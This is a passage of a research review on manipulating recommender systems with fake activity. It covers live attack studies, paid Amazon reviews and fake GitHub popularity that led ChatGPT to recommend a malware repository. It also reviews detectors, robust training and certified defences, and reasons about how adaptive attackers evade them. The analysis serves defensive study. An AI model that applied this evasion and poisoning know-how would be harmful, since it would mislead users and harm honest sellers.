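Simulated users respond as their designers specify, so simulations don't show how real people and real ranking systems react to fake activity. Researchers rarely attack live services, because the people who see the results haven't agreed to take part. Most field evidence comes from fraud that was already under way, or from experiments that changed a displayed vote or download count.

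### Fake co-visitations on five live sites

Yang and colleagues tested their co-visitation attack on live services: YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They targeted lists such as "People also viewed" and YouTube's "Up Next". On each site they picked 40 items at random, 20 to promote and 20 to demote. To promote a target, they had a program repeatedly open it together with an anchor, the item whose list the target was meant to appear in.

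The researchers spent about a week estimating hidden quantities, such as how often people visited each item, and then attacked for three weeks. Every 12 hours, the program checked which lists had changed and chose new anchors where necessary. The attacker therefore adapted to the target's responses, but by solving an optimisation problem based on an assumed scoring rule rather than by using reinforcement learning.

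On YouTube, each promoted video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos on average. Those videos had over 600,000 views in total, or about 3,000 each. Many of these views came before the attack, so the total doesn't show how many people saw the promoted video. On Yelp, a promoted business appeared in the lists of more than 20 others, and on LinkedIn, a promoted person appeared in about 15 more lists than before.

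A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube. Yang and colleagues attribute this to eBay hiding its view counts, which forced the attacker to guess how much fake activity each anchor needed. In their simulations, an attacker who saw only the recommendation lists achieved almost a third of the effect of one who knew all the co-visitation data.

To limit harm, the researchers kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies. They avoided very popular videos, mainly because they lacked the computing power to promote them. Avoiding them also kept the promoted videos away from the largest audiences. To test YouTube's personal recommendations, the researchers used 25 of their own accounts as victims. The share of accounts whose top ten recommendations included the target video rose as fake co-visitations increased from 2,500 to 10,000.

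Real users still saw the altered lists on all five sites. The paper discusses the risks to the companies and their users, but not to the owners of the items the researchers tried to demote, including businesses on Yelp and people on LinkedIn.

The tests show that fake activity could change live recommendations in 2017, but they give little evidence of how long the changes lasted. Yang and colleagues don't report what happened to the lists after the attack ended, or how similar items that weren't attacked fared. On Amazon, some of the altered lists disappeared during the test, because the site replaced "People who viewed this also viewed" with a list based on purchases once an item sold more than about five times in a certain period. The researchers left these items out of their results. YouTube had also begun to use a deep learning recommender by then, and the researchers didn't know whether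 their attack would work on it. Later work such as Reverse Attack read the lists of live services but attacked only local copies.

### How many rounds a live site allows

The lists took 24 to 48 hours to reflect new fake activity, and Yang and colleagues saw similar delays on the other sites. Their program checked every 12 hours and could give up on an anchor after two failed checks, so it may have abandoned some anchors just before their lists updated.

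The delay would be a greater problem for an attacker that learns by reinforcement. If the attacker waits for each injection to take effect, it can complete between 10 and 21 rounds in three weeks. KGAttack's 25 rounds would take 25 to 50 days, and an attack that needs hundreds of rounds would take most of a year or longer.

### What happened when sellers stopped buying reviews

*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studies products on Amazon whose sellers paid for five-star reviews. The detailed figures here come from the August 2021 manuscript, and the published version may differ slightly.

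Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. Researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day in 2020, with around 16,000 members each. A recruit bought the product and left a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price. For about 15 percent of products, the seller also paid a commission, averaging $6.24. Because each fake review came with a real purchase, a campaign changed Amazon's sales records as well as its ratings.

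Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants sampled posts from the groups, identified about 1,500 advertised products and noted the dates of each seller's first and last observed posts. The median campaign lasted six days and the mean was 23 days. The products had a median of 45 reviews and an average rating of 4.4 stars at the start, so most weren't new or badly rated.

The table shows how the products changed relative to the eight weeks before the first post, after adjusting for differences between products and between weeks. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithms. Lower numbers are better for sales rank and search position.

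| | First two weeks | Following weeks, up to week four |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | +0.11 stars | +0.03 stars (could be chance) |
| New reviews per week | +56% | +38% |
| Sales rank | −23% | −22% |
| Position in search results | −34% | −35% |

The ratings of new reviews soon returned to roughly their old level, but sales and search position stayed better for the whole four weeks. Estimated sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Not all of this increase came from the reviews, because the recruits' own purchases count as sales, and many sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during the campaign.

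Sales fell substantially after the last observed post, and within a week or two the number of new reviews and their average rating were also falling. New products gained more sales at first, but then had a similar drop. Search position, by contrast, stopped improving when the campaign ended but had not got much worse two months later.

This is some of the best evidence of a residual effect, because the researchers kept watching after the manipulation stopped, whereas CoSimRec's simulated attackers never stop. The product stayed easy to find for at least eight weeks, but its sales fell. He and colleagues conclude that search position is slow to change and that worse ratings caused the fall in sales. An attacker who measured only exposure would have thought the promotion was still working.

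The post-campaign results are descriptive, so other causes could have contributed. Sellers tended to start campaigns when sales were falling, and sales might have kept falling anyway. The study measured search results, and personal recommendations may respond differently.

### Why real buyers didn't sustain the promotion

The share of one-star reviews rose after the campaigns, and the extra sales did not bring good reviews from real buyers to replace the fake ones. Among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days when their campaign began, more than a fifth of new ratings two months after it ended were one-star.

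Some of this rise is automatic, because the share of one-star reviews goes up when fake five-star reviews stop arriving. But average ratings also ended up clearly lower than they had been four weeks before the last post. Most sellers probably hadn't begun buying reviews at that point, since the median campaign lasted six days. He and colleagues infer that many buyers were disappointed. Feedback from real users seems to have weakened the manipulation, as the bandit models predict for a target that people don't like much.

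### Separating the reviews from the advertising

To estimate how the paid reviews affected sales, He and colleagues used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in mid-March 2020. The sellers of 74 products happened to start their campaigns around that time, and Amazon deleted many of the reviews they paid for. The researchers compared these products with 1,307 others whose campaigns started at other times, after matching the two groups on characteristics such as age and number of reviews.

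The unlucky products gained almost no reviews, and their sales rank worsened by about 22 percent. The others' rank improved by about 16 percent, which is a 31 percent improvement relative to the unlucky group. (The paper reports 45.5 percent for the same comparison, apparently from converting the logarithm in the wrong direction.) Prices, coupons and advertising changed about equally in the two groups, so they probably don't explain the difference.

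As a check, the researchers moved the supposed date of the deletion four weeks earlier and four weeks later. With these false dates, the two groups' sales hardly differed. However, mid-March 2020 was also when the pandemic began to disrupt American shopping. The calculation allows for shocks that affected all products equally in a given week, but not for sudden changes in demand for particular products, which could still distort the result.

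This comparison is good evidence that fake reviews raised sales, but it covers only the first four weeks after a campaign began. It doesn't show how much the reviews contributed to later search position.

### Deletion came after the benefit

Amazon deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on the products in the study. It seems to have chosen fairly well, since the deleted reviews averaged 4.65 stars compared with 4.24 for the others, and had nearly twice as many photos, which sellers encouraged recruits to include. But it took a median of 53 days and a mean of over 100 days to delete them, and by then most campaigns had been over for weeks.

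A short promotion can still pay for itself. He and colleagues calculated how many extra sales a seller needs to recover the cost of one fake review. For a product that sells for $25 and costs $15 to make, a fake review costs the seller about $19.40, including about $4.40 in tax, payment fees and Amazon's commission. An ordinary sale earns $8 after the commission, so the seller needs about 2.4 extra sales. If the product costs $20 to make, the seller needs about 8.1.

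Sellers with high profit margins therefore have little need for an effect that outlasts the reviews. They can profit during the weeks before Amazon deletes the reviews and then start another campaign. If a product appears promoted for a year, the seller may have bought reviews repeatedly, even if the effect of each campaign faded quickly.

### One early vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested a much smaller push in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments on a news discussion site to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments received one artificial up-vote and 1,942 received one artificial down-vote. The rest were the comparison group.

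MIT News reported on an experiment in which researchers up-voted comments at random. The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32 percent more likely to vote for it, and its final rating from other users was 25 percent higher on average. Because the assignment was random, the quality of the comments can't explain the difference.

A rough calculation shows that the artificial vote must have affected many later readers to raise the total by 25 percent. Suppose 40 people see a comment and each has a 5 percent chance of voting for it, which gives two votes on average. If the artificial vote influenced only the next person, that person's chance would rise to 6.6 percent and the expected total would rise to 2.016, an increase of less than 1 percent. The vote could affect later readers because it remained part of the score they saw, and the real votes it attracted raised the score further.

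This is strong evidence that a push can last when people see its result, but weaker evidence that its effect keeps growing. The next reader's chance of voting rose by 32 percent and the final rating by 25 percent. The two measures aren't quite the same, but they suggest that the early advantage persisted without growing much.

The down-votes didn't have the opposite effect. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a short summary by Taylor (2013), explains that some people followed the negative vote while others corrected it, so the two responses cancelled out. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* adds that the down-voted comments received more down-votes than the comparison group, but their increase in up-votes was larger. A demotion attack that relied on visible negative votes could therefore have failed on this site.

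The researchers also checked whether the artificial up-vote had attracted more people who usually vote positively. They found little evidence of this, although both kinds of artificial vote attracted more votes overall. Taylor concludes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

The result may not hold everywhere, since up-votes influenced later votes on comments about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, fun or general news. Duncan Watts, a researcher who wasn't involved, told MIT News that the difference between up-votes and down-votes would make more sense if the site's users were generally positive.

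The study measured how people respond to a visible score. A recommender that also ranked high-scoring items higher could add to the effect, but it could just as well limit it by showing those items to people who don't like them.

### Songs with inverted download counts

Salganik and Watts tested a larger manipulation in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008). On their website, visitors could listen to and download songs by unknown bands, and could see how often others had downloaded each song. After the songs had built up real counts, the researchers inverted the ranking so that the least popular song appeared most popular. They then let new visitors' downloads update the counts.

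For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the real ranking didn't fully match the inverted one. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the site pointed them to songs they didn't like.

Results from an earlier experiment in the same music market may explain the recovery. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the experiment's data from 14,000 users and treated each download as two decisions. A visitor first decides whether to listen to a song, and then whether to download it. The visible counts and the song's place on the page affected the first decision but not the second.

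For example, suppose that 40 of every 100 visitors try a poor song at the top of the list and a tenth of them download it, for four downloads. Only ten visitors try a good song near the bottom, but half of them download it, for five downloads. The good song gains on the poor one and passes it. If only five visitors tried the good song, it would get 2.5 downloads and keep falling behind. A false ranking can therefore last when the poor song's advantage in exposure is proportionally larger than the good song's advantage in appeal, which also explains why only the best songs recovered.

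*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes another way a better option can recover. Some people resist the popular choice and pick what they think is best. Their choices give others a reason to do the same, until the better option takes the lead. Unlike Krumme and colleagues' explanation, this one relies on social influence to correct the ranking.

Recovery is probably harder on a service that shows only ten or twenty items. The music site listed all its songs, so a few visitors could always find a good one near the bottom. An item that a recommender has stopped showing gets few new clicks or none, as happened to the suppressed films in the bandit experiment.

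Salganik and Watts changed the displayed counts of every song at once, which an attacker with fake accounts can't do. An attacker who promoted one song by adding fake downloads would distort the market less, but could add more whenever the song began to fall.

### Faked popularity on GitHub

More recent evidence comes from GitHub, where programmers share code in collections called repositories. Users can star a repository or copy it (a "fork"), and the numbers of stars and forks serve as signs of popularity. *Manufactured credibility meets AI-assisted discovery (Island)* (Neely, 2026) summarises an October 2026 report by the security firm Island on 88 repositories that attackers had used to spread malware. The attackers had faked the stars, forks and development histories but kept the code's useful functions.

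Island's researchers asked ChatGPT, in a new, logged-out session, for the best Shopify integrations of a certain kind. One of the 88 repositories was among the top recommendations. Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary above search results, also recommended it.

Island can't say which signal caused the recommendation, or whether the attackers were trying to influence AI systems at all. The repository's working code or its description could have been enough. To test whether the fake popularity mattered, researchers would have to compare the repository with an otherwise identical one that had no fake stars or forks. They would also have to repeat the question many times, because chatbots' answers often vary.

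Island's earlier report, *AgentBaiting* (2026), describes a separate campaign with about 7,600 malicious repositories, more than 800 of which posed as add-ons for AI systems. These add-ons appeared more than 600 times in public AI registries and catalogues, and Island counted over 14 million downloads across the campaign. Downloads can include automated requests, so the number of people affected may be much smaller. The registries gave the add-ons more exposure, but that isn't evidence that a recommender learned from fake activity.

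Platforms such as TikTok publish counts of the fake accounts and likes they remove. These counts show that fake activity is common, but they are a poor measure of its effect. A rise can mean more fraud or better detection, and the counts don't show which items gained exposure before the platform removed the fake activity.

### Would anyone recognise a reinforcement learning attack?

None of the real campaigns described here is known to have used reinforcement learning. The Amazon sellers recruited people by hand, and Island's reports describe malware campaigns whose planning methods are mostly unknown.

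An outsider who sees only the fake activity could hardly tell whether a trained policy produced it, because a person who drops whatever isn't working, or a program like Yang and colleagues', would also change behaviour after seeing the results. The platform has complete logs, but even in those a learned profile might look like one written by a person or a language model. Clear evidence would probably have to come from the attacker's code or records.

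Real attackers may also have little reason to use the method. The median campaign on Amazon lasted six days, which would allow only three to six rounds of feedback, given the update delays that Yang and colleagues observed. Buying a few more reviews is simpler than training a policy on so little feedback. Attackers with a suitable surrogate could train in advance, but their activity on the platform would then show even less sign of learning.

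## Detection, robust training and provable limits

A platform can limit the effect of fake profiles without knowing how the attacker chose them. It can find and remove the profiles, train the recommender so that they matter less, or organise the training so that a given number of fake users can provably have only a limited effect. Researchers have reported near-perfect results for removal and for robust training, but only against attacks that took no account of the defence.

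### Checking whether a history makes sense

*Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that older detectors rely on assumptions about what fraud looks like or on labelled examples of it. They mostly examine patterns of ratings and clicks. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses the items' titles and descriptions, which can reveal an account whose choices don't fit together.

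SemanticShield first uses a low-compute filter to select accounts whose histories closely resemble another account's or contain a large share of unpopular items. It treats all other accounts as genuine. A fairly small language model then classifies each selected user as real or fake based on the items in their history. The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning, with a larger penalty for labeling a fake user as real than for labeling a real user as fake.

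The table shows how several detectors did against PoisonRec. Each cell gives the percentage of fake users caught, then the percentage of real users wrongly flagged.

| Detector | MovieLens-1M | MIND (news) | Amazon clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 0 / 17.0 | 100 / 43.6 | 80 / 31.1 |
| CBS | 95 / 1.6 | 87 / 1.7 | 27 / 2.3 |
| GAGE | 47 / 19.2 | 83 / 29.7 | 87 / 17.1 |
| DGA-MFCA | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 27.1 | 0 / 7.7 |
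| Llama 3 70B, not specially trained | 92 / 0.7 | 92 / 1.1 | 95 / 2.4 |
| SemanticShield | 100 / 0.07 | 100 / 0.23 | 100 / 0.53 |

The older detectors were inconsistent. DGA-MFCA, for example, caught every PoisonRec account on two data sets and none on the third. SemanticShield caught at least 98.3 percent of the fake users in every combination of six attacks and three data sets.

Even at its low error rates, SemanticShield wrongly flags about 4 real users on MovieLens-1M, 115 on MIND and 56 on the clothing data. Li and colleagues set the number of fake users at 1 percent of real ones, which is 106 on the clothing data, so about a third of the accounts flagged there would belong to real users. The proportion may have been higher in the actual test, because SemanticShield's detection rates are all multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests that each data set had 60 fake accounts. In that case,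 it flagged almost two real users for every fake one on MIND.

The researchers also trained SemanticShield on examples of the same six attacks, so its results on GOAT and FedRecAttack, which they left out of the training, are a better test. It caught at least 96.7 percent of the accounts in those two attacks, with similar error rates. The researchers don't report how often the target items still appeared in recommendations after the filtering.

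Profiles written by a language model should be harder to catch, because the model chooses items that fit together. Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026) tested this in *TH-GNN* with Agent4SR, the early version of AgentSA. Their detector combines the links between users and items with review texts and the timing of each account's activity. It caught about 83 percent of the fake users and wrongly flagged 4.4 percent of the real ones. At those rates, on a service with 1,000 real users and 10 fake ones, it would catch about 8 fake users and wrongly flag 44 real ones.

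Swarup and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.825 on this attack, which gives a much more favourable impression. With those error rates, F1 would be that high only if about a fifth of the tested accounts were fake, but they injected at most 5 percent. They also report beating SemanticShield, but the method they describe under that name compares each user's reviews with the average user's, so we can learn little about the original detector from the comparison.

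### Fake profiles are easier to learn

*Trust-GRS* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses the training loss to help distinguish fake data from real data. The researchers trained LightGCN on data from Douban, a Chinese review site, after each of nine attacks, including PoisonRec. Early in training, the loss fell faster on fake data than on real data every time. They suspect this is because fake users are few and resemble each other, so what the model learns from one fake profile helps it fit the others.

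The simplest way to use this finding is to train for five passes, delete the data with the lowest loss and restart training. In a test with the GOAT attack, everything in the lowest 0.5 percent was fake, but real data made up 2 percent of the lowest 1 percent, 18 percent of the lowest 5 percent and 35 percent of the lowest 10 percent. Some fake data had a higher loss and was not deleted, so the recommender still promoted the target items. At the largest deletions, recommendation accuracy fell by as much as 41 percent.

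### Training around the suspects

For this reason, Trust-GRS doesn't delete the suspicious data. It takes only the 0.5 percent of users with the lowest loss, nearly all of them fake, and looks for the items they have in common. Suppose this group has 30 users, of whom 28 clicked the target, 10 clicked a popular film and 1 clicked an obscure film. The method rescales the scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is 0. If it used simple counts, the popular film would get (10 − 1)/(28 − 1) = 0.33. With a cut-off of 0.6, only the target would count as fake. (The real scores come from a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages.)

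The recommender then trains on all the data but gives little or no weight to the suspected items and the users who favour them. This matters most in graph-based models such as LightGCN, where a fake profile's influence otherwise spreads along the links between users and items.

Trust-GRS seems to have the strongest recent result for robust training. Mu and colleagues tested it against 12 attacks, including PoisonRec, CLeaR and the older gradient attack PGA, on three data sets with a fake-user budget of 5 percent. It reduced the target items' HR@50 to zero in all 36 cases. Without a defence, PoisonRec had reached only about 0.002, so there wasn't much to remove. But CLeaR had reached up to 0.095 on contrastive recommenders, which Trust-GRS also reduced to zero.

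A hit ratio of zero is less reassuring for sellers. All the targets were unpopular items that no one had been recommended before the attack, so the test can't distinguish between undoing a promotion and hiding the item altogether. The defence could also hide a product from its genuine fans. A seller might even inject clumsy fake profiles that favour a competitor's product to get it hidden. The researchers didn't test either case.

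Users can also get worse recommendations. Stronger attacks produced profiles more like real ones, and the researchers had to lower the cut-off to stop them. Under CLeaR, this reduced recommendation accuracy by up to 31 percent. An operator would have to choose the cut-off without knowing which attack, if any, was under way.

### Training against small shifts

Adversarial training doesn't try to identify fake users at all. While the model learns, the defender repeatedly shifts its parameters in the direction that hurts the recommendations most, and trains it to do well anyway:

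$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L_{rec}(\theta+\delta)$$

SharpAP uses the same idea to make an attack more robust. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) analyses why the training helps, including when fake users are present. The analysis uses a simplified model where every rating is positive or negative.

Xie and colleagues tested three existing defences against newer attacks. PCA removes suspected fake users, APT adds the defender's own fake users to make the model more robust, and PamaCF is a form of adversarial training that adjusts the size of the perturbation for each user. The table gives HR@10 for the RevAdv attack with SharpAP. The values without an attack are approximate because they come from percentages in the paper.

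| | BPR | LightGCN |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.0181 | 0.0259 |
| Attack with PCA | 0.0162 | 0.0241 |
| Attack with APT | 0.0154 | 0.0253 |
| Attack with PamaCF | 0.0146 | 0.0216 |

PamaCF did best of the three defences, removing about half of the attack's gain on BPR and two fifths on LightGCN. APT had almost no effect on LightGCN. These results are modest, especially since the attack wasn't designed to evade any of the defences.

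### A guarantee by majority vote

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a defence designed to hold up against new attacks. It trains many recommenders, each on a small random group of users, and combines their votes to produce every user's list. A fake user can influence only the recommenders whose group includes it. For a given number of fake users *e*, the researchers prove that at least *r* of the N recommended items stay on the list, whatever the fake users rate.

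Ten real users form 45 possible pairs, and a separate recommender is trained on each pair. Each user belongs to nine pairs, and only the nine recommenders trained on those pairs vote on that user's recommendations. Each votes for one item. If item A gets five votes, B gets three and C gets one, and the list has two places, the user sees A and B.

One fake user adds one pair that includes her, and so one vote. If the attacker gives it to C, C has two votes and B still has three, so both A and B stay on her list and *r* is 2. With two fake users, C could tie with B, and *r* falls to 1, which guarantees only that at least one of A and B stays. To push both off, the attacker would have to bring two other items up to A's five votes. C needs four more votes and an item with none needs five, so this takes nine fake users. The guarantee of *r* = 1 therefore holds for two to eight fake users.

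In general, let *n* be the number of real users and *s* the size of each group. If every recommender names one item, at least *r* items survive when

$$p_r > \min_{1\le c\le N-r+1}\frac{P_c+\sigma}{c}, \qquad \sigma=\frac{s}{n+e}\,\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac{s}{n}$$

Here $p_r$ is the vote share of the *r*-th strongest item to be protected, and $P_c$ is the total vote share of the weakest *c* items among the N − r + 1 strongest other items. σ represents the votes that the attacker can control, which is *e*/45 in the example. In practice nobody can train every possible recommender, so PORE estimates the vote shares from a random sample. The settings allow at most a 0.1 percent chance that any user's certified number is wrong.

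The formula also gives the most that PORE could certify under the main experimental settings, which used lists of ten items and groups of 200 users on MovieLens-100K or 500 on MovieLens-1M. The table assumes the ideal case, where the protected items split all the clean votes equally.

| Fake users | Items guaranteed at best, MovieLens-100K (943 users) | Items guaranteed at best, MovieLens-1M (6,040 users) |
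|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 5 | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| 27 | 0 | 1 of 10 |

The guarantee disappears at 11 fake users on the smaller data set and at 28 on the larger. The usual attack budget of 1 percent is 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M, more than twice what PORE can handle with these settings. Using smaller groups would raise this limit, but each recommender would have less data to train on.

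Recommendations for real users lose little accuracy when there is no attack. With an item-based recommender and somewhat larger groups, the share of top-ten recommendations that matched users' held-out ratings went from 33.1 to 33.3 percent on MovieLens-100K and from 27.0 to 26.3 percent on MovieLens-1M. The main drawback is the amount of computing required, since the researchers trained 100,000 recommenders to calculate the guarantees.

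### What the guarantee leaves open for promotion

The proof assumes that the attacker knows everything and controls every vote from any group containing a fake user, so it also covers an attacker that uses reinforcement learning, however good its feedback. But it covers only untargeted attacks, which try to make recommendations worse in general. An attacker promoting an item needs only one place on each list, so even if nine of the ten items were guaranteed for every user, the promoted item could take the tenth place and reach an HR@10 of 1.

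Only a guarantee for all ten places would rule this out, and with these settings PORE can't give one on MovieLens-100K against even one fake user. Jia and colleagues leave it to future work to limit how many real users could see a promoted item.

The guarantee also doesn't limit amplification. It assumes that real users' records stay the same, so if people click on a promoted item, their clicks count as genuine and can enter any group. The number *e* has to include fake accounts from all earlier rounds, so an attacker who adds three accounts a round would exceed the limit on MovieLens-100K in the fourth round. The calculation also needs data without fake users, which a service already under attack may not have.

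### Giving the attacker worse feedback

An attacker like PoisonRec needs feedback on whether its injections worked. A platform could limit this feedback by delaying its public counts, rounding them, adding noise or retraining at irregular times. None of the defence studies above tested such limits, and the other evidence is indirect. DRLAttack usually did worse with fewer spy accounts, and Yang and colleagues had less success on eBay, which hid its view counts.

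In the earlier example, an item's count of about 1,000 views a day varied by about 32 by chance. To tell apart two policies whose effects differ by 20 views a day, an attacker would need roughly 20 days of data on each. If the platform added random noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each day's count, the attacker would need about 220 days on each. The platform would have to keep the noise fixed for each day's count, since otherwise the attacker could reload the page many times and average out the noise.

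Irregular retraining would have a similar effect. If the time between updates varied from one to seven days, an attacker who always waited a week to be sure the model had updated would need almost six months for KGAttack's 25 rounds, instead of 25 days with daily updates. But real users would get staler recommendations.

Honest sellers use view counts to judge their prices and advertising. The platform could show the exact numbers only to the seller, but the seller is often the one with a reason to promote the item. Spy accounts would also still work, because a recommender has to show people its recommendations. Limits on feedback would hardly affect attackers like LOKI and AgentSA, which don't need feedback on whether the attack is working. For other attackers, these limits would probably slow some and lead others to change their method.

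### Attackers that respond to the defence

In the SemanticShield experiments, the attacks generated their profiles against LightGCN, and the detector then examined the finished profiles. On a live service, the detector would already be running while the attacker learned. Only profiles that the detector missed would earn a reward, so a reinforcement learning policy would drift towards profiles that get through, even if the attacker didn't know about the detector.

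Suppose one kind of fake profile is worth 10 to the attacker and another is worth 4, and a new detector catches 95 percent of the first kind and 40 percent of the second. In a test that uses only the first kind, the detector reduces the attacker's expected gain from 10 to 0.5. An attacker who adapts to the detector would switch to the second kind and still gain 2.4. The detector is useful in both cases, but the test understates the remaining threat by a factor of about five.

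The defences described here leave fairly obvious room for such a response. SemanticShield's language model only checks accounts that fail the first filter, so varied profiles made up mostly of popular items might avoid it entirely. Trust-GRS relies on fake users resembling each other enough to produce the early gap in training loss, but they may not. When Xie and colleagues plotted how LightGCN represents users, RevAdv's fake users formed tight clusters, but SharpAP's were scattered among the real ones. Mu and colleagues suggest that future attacks could smooth out the differences that their defence depends on.

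A convincing test would train the attacker against the defence, under the same budget, and then measure how much promotion remains and how many real users the defence harms. None of these studies did this, although AGAS, which monitors whether the system is discounting its accounts, largely evaded five existing detectors. PORE's guarantee holds without such a test, but it doesn't cover promotion, so a claim that PORE limits promotion would need one.

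Platforms also have to decide how quickly to remove fake accounts. If they remove one immediately, the attacker learns which profile failed. Removing many together weeks later makes it harder for the attacker to work out what exposed them. But the Amazon sellers had usually finished their campaigns long before their fake reviews disappeared, so waiting may protect the detector but harm honest competitors.
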